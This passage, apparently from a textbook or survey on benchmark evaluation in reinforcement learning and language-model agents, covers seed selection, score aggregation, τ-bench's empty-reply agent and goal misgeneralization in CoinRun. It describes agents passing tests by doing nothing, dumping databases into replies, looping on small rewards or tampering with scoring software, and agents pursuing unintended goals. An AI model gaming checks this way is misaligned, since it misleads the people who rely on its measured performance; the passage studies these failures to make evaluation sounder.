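$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

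The step size $\alpha$ is a hyperparameter. The method works better when it also adjusts the steps to the spread of the rewards, puts all measurements on a common scale, and ignores the least promising directions.

This was enough for random search to compete with the neural networks. On Hopper, a one-legged body, it reached the target score after 1,973 episodes on average, compared with 10,000 for TRPO, a popular method for training neural networks. On Humanoid, the hardest task, it found policies with an average reward above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. But on Walker2d it needed 24,000 episodes, compared with 14,250 for TRPO, and on HalfCheetah it reached 5,024 points, compared with about 11,500 for soft actor-critic, a newer method.

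*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) partly explains why random search over a policy's parameters can work well. It describes a case in which trying random actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, while randomly changing the policy's parameters means searching only 17. Searching over parameters has the advantage when episodes are long and the policy is small.

The linear policy's high scores show that success in these tasks was poor evidence for the value of neural networks or the more complicated algorithms. They don't show that the tasks fail to test walking, because a linear policy, unlike the Brute, responds to what it observes, and the trained bodies do move. The method also needed little enough computation to run with 100 seeds per task, at a time when published comparisons used three to six. About 70% of runs succeeded on most tasks, but only 20% did on Walker2d. Some of the trained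 Humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

The same experiments exposed a defect in the scoring of Humanoid. The body earns a bonus of 5 points at every timestep until it falls, so standing still for 1,000 timesteps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing. One published study had counted 2,500 points as success and another 5,280. A Humanoid that stands still passes the first threshold and comes close to the second. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead. They also removed the bonus during training, because random search often got stuck on policies that made the body stand still.

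The rankings date from 2018, and newer methods have since followed the neural-network methods in them. Mania and colleagues also used three runs, to match the custom of the time, and the results of Patterson and colleagues on PuddleWorld suggest that three are too few.

### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench tests language-model agents as customer-service staff. In each of its 50 airline tasks, a simulated customer asks for, say, a new flight or a refund. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to look up and change bookings, and it is supposed to follow the airline's rules. At the end, a program compares the booking database with the expected one and, in some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text.

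Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returns only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty replies passed because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that can't be changed under the rules, and the agent should notice this and refuse. On these tasks, the scoring program counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that never reads the request also passes. Only 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks are of this kind, so doing nothing gains little there.

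The empty agent's lead of three percentage points over GPT-4o is small, about one and a half tasks. The share of other results that fall below its score of 38% matters more. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard page run by researchers at Princeton, lists 26 results for models released up to August 2025, and half of them are below 38%. On *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from the same group with results for the same 50 tasks, 4 of 13 agents are below 38%.

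Those agents are not necessarily worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. Suppose one agent handles 18 of the 31 possible requests correctly but wrongly gives in to every customer it should refuse. It scores 36%, less than the empty agent's 38%, even though the empty agent fulfills no requests. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't correct this, because a serious agent can fail the tasks that the empty agent passes. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would show the difference.

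Zhu and colleagues divide such problems into failures of *task validity* and failures of *outcome validity*. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task when and only when it has the skill in question. A benchmark that leaves the answers where the agent can read them lacks task validity, because the agent can produce a correct result without the skill. A benchmark has outcome validity if the scoring program reports success when and only when the agent has solved the task. A programming benchmark whose tests miss some bugs lacks outcome validity, because a faulty program can pass.

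Zhu and colleagues classify the empty agent's success inconsistently. The introduction to their paper treats it as a failure of task validity, while a later section lists it among the scoring problems. Their project page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The right classification depends on how the task is stated. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the empty agent has solved it, and the fault is that solving it takes no skill. But if the agent is supposed to recognise a forbidden request and refuse it, the empty agent has failed and the scoring program wrongly reports success. This second reading is closer to what τ-bench is meant to measure, and it implies that the program should check that the agent told the customer no.

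Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks also contain errors, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory rules or ambiguous descriptions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore uses only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly on this cleaned set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task and reports high confidence.

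The empty agent may still pass some tasks after these 24 are removed, because a task can have a correct answer key and still reward inaction. It passed 19 of the original 50, so its score on the remaining 26 could be anywhere from 0 to 73%, depending on how many of those 19 are left. Anyone who uses the cleaned set should run the empty agent on it again.

### Retrying until the tests pass

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and by 2024 several elaborate agents had high scores on it. Reflexion asks the language model to reflect on its failed attempts, LDB debugs the failed program, and LATS explores alternative solutions in a branching search. All of them run each program on the example tests that come with the problem. Kapoor and colleagues used the same example tests for three much simpler agents:

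- *Retry* calls the model up to five times, until a program passes the tests.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

The three trivial agents do not plan, reflect or debug. Yet over five runs of each, there was no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best elaborate agent. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost more than 50 times as much.

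Retrying works well because the agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. If a model solves a problem on half its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, which is why more randomness may help. Even on very hard problems, performance can keep improving over many retries. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million.

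Higher accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a new design is better, because the gain may come from paying for more attempts. A fair comparison gives the simple method the same budget. A researcher could run warming on HumanEval more than 50 times for the price of running LATS once. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether planning and debugging help on HumanEval, and expect that they may help on harder programming tasks. Retrying also depends on a reliable test that the agent can run before it commits to an answer. A customer-service agent, for example, can't undo a refund to the wrong passenger by trying again.

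In a later project from the same group, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to nine benchmarks, recording 21,730 rollouts with nine models at a cost of about $40,000. For each benchmark they drew the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent, or random mixture of agents, beats on accuracy at the same or lower cost. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

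Some results from the τ-bench leaderboard show what each number hides. The last row adds the agent with empty replies, whose cost is close to zero:

| Model behind the agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | $11.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | $42.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | $180.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 28% | $0.31 |
| None (empty replies) | 38% | about $0 |

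The first two agents look equal on accuracy, but one costs nearly four times as much as the other. Ranking by cost alone would favour Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fails almost three-quarters of the tasks, and the empty agent, which is cheaper still. Differences of two percentage points mean little here because they amount to one task in a single run.

The leaderboard places three of these agents on the frontier, namely o4-mini High, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash High. Kapoor and colleagues start every frontier at zero accuracy for zero cost, because one can always choose not to use an agent. But using no agent scores 38% on the airline tasks if the scoring is the same as in the test by Zhu and colleagues. If the frontier starts at 38%, only o4-mini High and the empty agent remain on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash High drops off immediately. DeepSeek V3 drops off because giving 48% of the tasks to o4-mini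 High and ignoring the rest would cost the same, $5.43, and pass more tasks, about 47%.

Costs in dollars also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but in only one when it is measured in dollars. Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024 that evaluators report token counts alongside prices so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

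### Shortcuts that the known trivial agents miss

A benchmark that defeats every trivial agent tried so far may still be vulnerable to another. Balanced environments, for example, do not defeat a random agent that stops while it is ahead. Sticky actions defeat the Brute, but in some Atari games an agent can still raise its score by circling through a loop of small rewards and ignoring what a human player would see as the goal. On τ-bench, requiring a written refusal would stop the empty agent, but not an agent that refuses every request. It also would not stop an agent that copies the whole database into its reply, which passes another 2% of the airline tasks because the reply is bound to contain the required text. Agents can also get high scores by interfering with the scoring software, which none of the trivial agents described here would reveal.

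Trivial agents can also show only that a benchmark passes agents without the skill it tests, not that it wrongly fails agents with that skill. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. To find such errors, they recommend running a solver that already has the correct solution. If it fails a task, the task or its scoring is broken.

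Sometimes the fault lies in the serious agent rather than the benchmark. The τ-bench software came with a ready-made agent whose instructions included worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for a full evaluation, when they used a language model to search records of the agents' actions. They removed that agent's results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

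## Luck across runs and averages across tasks

A benchmark can rank learning algorithms wrongly even if every trivial agent fails it. An algorithm's score usually comes from only a few training runs, so luck affects it. The score is also usually an average over several tasks, so it depends on how much each task counts.

### Reporting the best run

Suppose the scores of an algorithm's runs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A researcher who trains the algorithm $n$ times and reports only the highest score will, on average, report

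$$\mathbf{E}[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. Any of the $n$ runs can be the best, which gives the factor $n$, and the other $n-1$ must all fall below it, which gives the power of $\Phi$. The inflation $c_n$ grows quickly at first and then slows down:

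| Runs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

If an algorithm averages 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 200, the best of five runs will average 1,233 points and the best of ten 1,308. A rival that averages 1,200 will look worse if its developers report the mean of all its runs. Averaging the top few runs reduces the inflation, but the best two of five still average 0.83 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean.

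Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers. Two reported only their top runs, the best five in one case and the best two or three in the other. *Let's Play Again* (2019) describes choosing which seeds to report as a multiple-comparisons problem and adds that researchers can easily fall into it without knowing.

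Real scores are often not normally distributed, and the best run can then be even less informative. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions passed a test of normality. Some had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did not. On the pendulum-swingup task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. Someone who trains PPO five times on this task and reports the best run will report a success 99.8% of the time, because the probability that all five runs fail is only $0.3^5$.

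A researcher can also test an agent repeatedly during a single training run and report the highest score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found a case in which this reversed a ranking. The developers of an algorithm called CURL had used a similar rule and reported that it outscored an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

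### Conclusions from a few runs

Reporting the average of all runs avoids selection, but a small sample can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. One split can't establish how often such false differences arise, but a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about one such split in twenty.

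In their comparisons of algorithms, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, Henderson and colleagues themselves relied on five seeds.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small samples lead to a wrong ranking. They ran four algorithms 250 times on each of six small tasks, with every combination of hyperparameters they wanted to consider, and treated the resulting order as the truth. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few runs at a time from this collection, tuning each algorithm on them and ranking the four. The table gives the share of simulated papers with a wrong order:

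| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Thirty runs gave an accurate average for DQN on PuddleWorld in the earlier example, but ranking four tuned algorithms is harder. The researcher has to find each algorithm's best setting and estimate its score, and luck affects both steps.

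Agarwal and colleagues did a similar study on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, while most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the results. The field usually compared algorithms by their median score over the games, and several published medians were far too high or too low. For instance, DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures suggested the opposite. They also compared one algorithm, SPR, with a copy whose scores they had raised by 10%, and needed 100 runs to detect the improvement with medians.

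The problem affected Procgen, a collection of 16 games, as well as Atari. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that a new algorithm beats an older one on a randomly chosen Procgen task. The probability that UCB-DrAC beats PLR was only 40–50%, even though UCB-DrAC was supposed to be an improvement. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%.

These results are about papers from before 2022, and current teaching is stricter. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single lucky seed is not evidence and recommends using several seeds and recording enough detail to rerun each one. Agarwal and colleagues note that fixing and publishing the seeds doesn't solve the problem, because the algorithm may still do badly with other seeds.

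Tanaka and Mahmood criticize many recent papers for reporting a confidence interval around a score averaged over many tasks, but not how much the runs on any one task differ. A confidence interval describes how precisely researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs. With enough runs, a paper could report PPO's average on pendulum-swingup very precisely without revealing that 30% of the runs fail.

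### Mean, median and interquartile mean

To compare algorithms over many tasks, researchers first put the scores on a common scale. On Atari, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human player. Researchers then summarise the scores in a single number, and how they choose to summarise them can decide the algorithms' ranking.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs per task, the researcher pools all $MN$ scores, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here are two invented agents that each play eight games once:

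| Agent | Scores, sorted | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Agent A has the higher mean because it scores 7.5 in one game. It also has the higher median, because the median depends only on the two middle scores and excludes A's three zeros. The interquartile mean drops the 7.5 and keeps one of the zeros, which is enough to put B ahead. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median between small samples, so researchers can detect a given improvement with fewer runs.

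But the interquartile mean hides failures in the lowest quarter. If agent B scored 0 in its two worst games instead of 0.3 and 0.4, its interquartile mean would still be 0.53. Jordan, White and colleagues use the plain mean for this reason in *Position* (2024). They argue that someone looking for an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the worst results.

A *performance profile* avoids choosing a single number. For every threshold $\tau$, it plots the share of scores above that threshold:

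$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

In this formula, $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, all of B's scores are above 0.2, compared with five of A's eight. A still has five scores above 0.55, while B has three. The two curves cross, so which agent is better depends on whether the user cares more about avoiding failures or reaching high scores. When one curve is higher everywhere, the choice of summary matters much less.

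All these summaries are estimates, so they need an indication of their uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues recommend *stratified bootstrap intervals*, which a researcher calculates as follows:

1. For each task, draw $N$ runs at random from the $N$ recorded runs, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the interquartile mean, from the new collection of scores.
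3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The word "stratified" refers to the first step, which draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the scores.

Bootstrapping can't produce outcomes that the sample lacks, such as the rare failures missing from the ten PuddleWorld runs. Studies disagree on how many runs are enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten per task gave good intervals on Atari 100k, while Jordan and colleagues (2024) advise against trusting the method with fewer than 100. Their tests differed in difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm's median and interquartile mean over 26 games, while Jordan and colleagues used the mean over at most 14 tasks and counted a failure if any of eight algorithms had an interval that missed its true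 value.

### When a few tasks decide the ranking

Even with unlimited runs, an average over tasks can mislead. Henderson and colleagues tested four algorithms on four simulated bodies, with five runs each. The last three columns of this table follow from their scores:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Swimmer | Plain mean | Mean ratio to TRPO | Mean ratio to DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
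| DDPG | 5,037 | 1,632 | 1,582 | 31 | 2,071 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,546 | 2,285 | 50 | 2,192 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 2,715 | 2,926 | 107 | 2,198 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 2,965 | 3,072 | 214 | 1,876 | 1.00 | 2.73 |

TRPO has the best score on three of the four tasks but the lowest plain mean. Scores differ by up to 3,800 points on HalfCheetah but by less than 200 on Swimmer, so HalfCheetah largely determines the ranking by mean and Swimmer barely affects it.

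A common remedy is to divide each score by that of a reference algorithm on the same task. Jordan and colleagues (2020) warn that averaging these ratios can produce an arbitrary order, as it does for these four algorithms. DDPG comes first and TRPO last when TRPO is the reference, and the whole order reverses when DDPG is. This happens because ratios are inflated on tasks where the reference does badly. DDPG gets 4.0 on HalfCheetah relative to TRPO, while TRPO gets 6.9 on Swimmer relative to DDPG. The geometric mean gives the same order whatever the reference, with PPO narrowly ahead of TRPO. None of these orders is certain, because the intervals from five runs are wide. DDPG's 95% interval on HalfCheetah, for example, is 3,664 to 6,574.

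Scaling scores by human performance has a similar weakness. Agarwal and colleagues report that two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, have normalised scores above 50 in the Atari game James Bond. That game alone adds more than 0.9 to an average over 55 games, while human-level play in all 55 would give an average of 1.

An agent can also do well on average by specialising. Suppose a benchmark has four kinds of puzzle with four levels of difficulty each. One agent solves the easiest level of every kind, and another solves all four levels of one kind and nothing else. Both pass 4 of the 16 tasks. If the designers then add ten more puzzles of the kind the second agent solves, its score rises to 54% while the first agent's may fall to 15%, although neither agent has changed. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), a paper co-written by Hernández-Orallo, argues that researchers need to know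 whether progress comes from generality or from exploiting particular families of problems. It adds that generality only makes sense in relation to difficulty. The first agent above, for instance, is general only at the easiest level.

### Percentiles and an adversary that sets the weights

Jordan and colleagues' 2020 method addresses both how to scale scores and how to weight tasks. It puts scores on a common scale by converting them to *performance percentiles*. A score's percentile is the share of a reference algorithm's runs on the same task that did no better. On Cartpole, for example, Patterson and colleagues found that about 70% of DQN's runs ended near 20 points and the other 30% near 250. With DQN as the reference, scores of 100 and 200 therefore both have a percentile of about 0.7, and a score of 300 has a percentile close to 1. The percentile reflects how lucky the reference algorithm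 would have to be to do better, rather than how many points were gained.

The choice of reference and the weights of the tasks come from an imaginary game between two players. One player picks an algorithm and wants a high percentile. The other picks a task and a reference algorithm and wants a low one. At equilibrium, the second player's choices are probabilities $q_{j,k}$ over tasks $j$ and reference algorithms $k$, and these serve as the weights in the overall score:

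$$y_i = \sum_j \sum_k q_{j,k}\,\mathbf{E}\left[F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})\right]$$

Here $X_{i,j}$ is the score of algorithm $i$ on task $j$, and $F_{k,j}$ converts it to a percentile of algorithm $k$'s runs.

Suppose a benchmark uses a fixed reference and has nine nearly identical mazes and one balancing task. Algorithm A has a percentile of 0.9 in the mazes and 0.2 in balancing, while B has 0.4 in the mazes and 0.6 in balancing. With equal weights for all ten tasks, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.42. In the game, the second player puts a total weight of 4/9 on the mazes and 5/9 on balancing, because any other split would let the first player do better by choosing A or B. Both algorithms then score 0.51. An algorithm that is worse at everything, with 0.3 in the mazes and 0.1 in balancing, scores 0.19. Adding more mazes does not change these scores, because the second player spreads the same 4/9 over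 more of them.

The method treats A and B as equal, which is little help to someone who mainly needs to solve mazes. The weights also depend on which algorithms are included, so adding one can change every score.

Jordan and colleagues applied the method to 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each task. Each run drew its hyperparameters at random from fixed ranges, without tuning. Two algorithms that adjust their own step size, Sarsa-Parl2 and Q-Parl2, scored 0.46 and 0.44. The third-best algorithm scored 0.16, and PPO came last with 0.05. Even after 1.65 million runs, the confidence intervals showed only that the top two were better than the other nine, and left the order within each group uncertain.

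PPO ranked last when its settings were chosen at random. According to Jordan and colleagues, all the algorithms came close to the best possible performance on these tasks when well tuned, and they differed mainly in how often they failed.

### Two versions of the same task

Weights can only balance the tasks in a benchmark, and the choice of those tasks also affects the result. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared two versions of Hopper, a one-legged body that has to hop forward without falling. One is from OpenAI Gym and the other is from the DeepMind Control Suite, both standard task collections that run on the same physics simulator. In the Gym version, an episode ends when the body falls. In the DeepMind version, the episode continues for 1,000 steps, and a fallen body gets no reward until it gets up. The DeepMind body also has one more joint, and its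 reward per step is between 0 and 1.

Voelcker and colleagues trained the algorithms from scratch in each version, with 30 seeds. Soft actor-critic solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, matched or beat soft actor-critic in Gym but earned no reward in DeepMind's version. A researcher who tested only in Gym could therefore recommend the two model-based algorithms, which they would have rejected had they tested only in DeepMind's version.

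Voelcker and colleagues also tested the Gym version with episodes that continue after a fall, because the way episodes end seemed a likely cause of the gap. MBPO did worse, but soft actor-critic and ALM scored about the same as before. Early endings therefore can't explain most of the gap.

They mattered more for a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which receives no reward from the task and tries to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. In the original experiments, where a fall ended the episode, it learned various ways of moving. In the DeepMind version, where a fall didn't end the episode, it learned static poses, which are also easy to tell apart, and the body dropped straight into each one and stayed there.

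Voelcker and colleagues argue that the different results matter even though the two bodies differ, because researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for a wider class of problems. A ranking that changes with an extra joint and a new reward is weak evidence about that class. All four algorithms first appeared in papers that used the Gym version, which may have favoured them there. Learning a model can still work on the DeepMind version, where TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well.

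### One setting for every environment

Tuning an algorithm separately for each task inflates its scores again, because the researcher picks the best result. Patterson and colleagues tried 48 settings for each of their two deep learning algorithms. If all 48 were equally good and a researcher ran each three times, the setting that looked best would on average score about 1.3 standard deviations above its true mean.

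Their *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark* requires one setting for all tasks. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for instance three.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded runs on that task, by any algorithm with any setting, that scored lower.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average over the tasks.
4. Run that setting many more times on every task and report the new results.

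The third step averages over all tasks, so three runs on each of six tasks give 18 results per setting. The fourth step uses new runs, so its score isn't inflated by picking the setting that happened to score best.

DeepQ, a variant of DQN, seemed reliable on all six tasks when tuned separately for each. When one setting had to serve every task, the setting with the best overall average did worse than random action on Cliff World and Lunar Lander, but made up for it on the other four. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing settings on two randomly selected tasks, but the ranking over all six varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting. Atari researchers have similarly tuned on five games and reported results for all 57.

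In 10,000 simulated applications with three tuning runs, the benchmark always produced the correct overall order of the four algorithms. One application took 1,762 hours of processor time. Separate tuning with ten runs took 2,208 hours and often got the order wrong. This comparison favors the benchmark, because its final step used 250 runs per algorithm and task, whereas the 2,208 hours covered only tuning runs. An overall order is also easier to establish than a correct order on every task, and Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent.

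Patterson and colleagues also used the benchmark to settle a disagreement about DDPG, which explores by adding random noise to its actions. Some researchers preferred Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each disturbance resembles the previous one, to independent noise at every step. Patterson and colleagues tested 36 settings on 28 tasks, then ran the chosen ones 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference overall. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did better on 10 of the 28 tasks, but by a large margin on only one, in which a two-legged body has to run. A paper that included that task and few others could have reported a clear improvement.

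### The cost of more runs and tasks

All these remedies need computing time. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games, under the standard rules, take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100 runs on each game would take one processor more than 50 years.

In 2024, Jordan and colleagues examined how many runs a reliable ranking needs. They estimated the true scores of eight algorithms on 14 small tasks by running each algorithm about 334,000 times on each task, then simulated evaluations with 10 to 1,000 runs. With 100 runs and equal weights, the confidence intervals were about 0.15 wide, on a scale mostly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task, particularly when the top algorithms were close. Adversarial weights widened the intervals to about 0.18 with 100 runs, because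 the weights themselves are uncertain. Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty in the overall score, but each added task needs its own runs.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that most projects have the computing time for only three to ten runs, and ask researchers to report intervals and make weaker claims. They doubt that faster computers will help, because researchers will use them for more demanding benchmarks. Patterson and colleagues prefer small tasks, on which even a university laboratory can do hundreds of runs. Jordan and colleagues point out in a 2020 paper that researchers already do many tuning runs that they never report. Without tuning, that computing time could go into measuring performance. They also found that programs in a fast language such as Julia or C++ ran about 100 times faster than similar ones in Python.

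By 2024, Jordan and colleagues had become more pessimistic about rankings and recommended asking different questions. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from one large conference in 2022, 91% compared algorithms' performance, but only 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Their example of a different approach uses a small grid of four rooms, with a modest reward ten steps from the start and a larger one 17 steps away. They compared ways of exploring the grid, measuring both the return from the usual starting point and how close the agent came to the best possible behaviour from every cell. Starting episodes in rarely visited cells improved the agent's behaviour across much more of the grid. Unlike a benchmark rank, this result suggests when the method should be useful.

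The experiment still used 100 runs per method, and an engineer can't learn from it which algorithm will do best on a large problem. Jordan and colleagues keep benchmarks for checking that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment. When a system is too expensive to train more than once, they suggest pausing training, briefly switching to another exploration method, measuring the effect, and then restoring the saved state to try the next method.

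## Changing the environment to find what the agent relies on

Moving the dock to the other end of the corridor identifies the robot that always moves right. The designer could also have found this rule by reading the robot's program, but a trained neural network contains no readable rule of this kind, so researchers have to infer what it relies on from its behaviour. They make a task variation, a controlled change to one feature of the environment, and check whether the agent behaves differently.

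### Levels the agent has never seen

The simplest variation is a new level of the same game. A program can generate thousands of levels by placing walls, platforms and enemies at random. Researchers train the agent on some of these levels and test it on the others. If the agent succeeds in 98% of its training levels but only 70% of the new ones, part of its success depends on having seen the levels before.

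Karl Cobbe and colleagues built the platform game CoinRun for this kind of test. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they found that agents trained on as many as 16,000 levels still did better on those levels than on new ones. CoinRun later became part of the Procgen benchmark.

A small gap shows that the agent hasn't merely memorised its training levels, but not that it has learned the intended task, because the new levels come from the same generator. For example, a generator might vary the corridor's length and wall colour but always put the dock on the right. The robot that always moves right would then do equally well in old and new corridors, so its gap would be zero.

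### A coin in an unexpected place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. Touching it ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward available. The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

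For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. The researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do harm that is beyond an incompetent one.

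An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

The failure became much rarer when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. These few levels were enough to change what most agents learned, even though they made little difference to the training score. An agent that always ran safely to the end would miss the coin in at most 2% of all training levels and average at least 9.8 points out of 10, and a researcher could easily overlook the missing 0.2 points.

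More variety doesn't always help so quickly. In a second experiment, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on the location until this region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small, whereas running to the right can miss a randomly placed coin.

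An agent running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. To distinguish between these, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the first goal. Given that sample, this agent's true rate of stopping at the wall is probably below 3%.

PPO trains two parts of the same network: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The wall mattered more to the critic's predictions than to the actor's behaviour. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the wall, and its predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The actor's behaviour and the critic's predictions therefore fit different substitutes for the coin.

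A shortcut can also be a useful step towards the goal. In a third game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a detour of 100 steps reduces the value of the last chest by about 10%.

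### Colour, shape and the random seed

Sometimes two features predict the reward equally well, and neither is obviously the right one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, with the line in a random place each time. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 episodes, it went to the gem 89% of the time. (They left out episodes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

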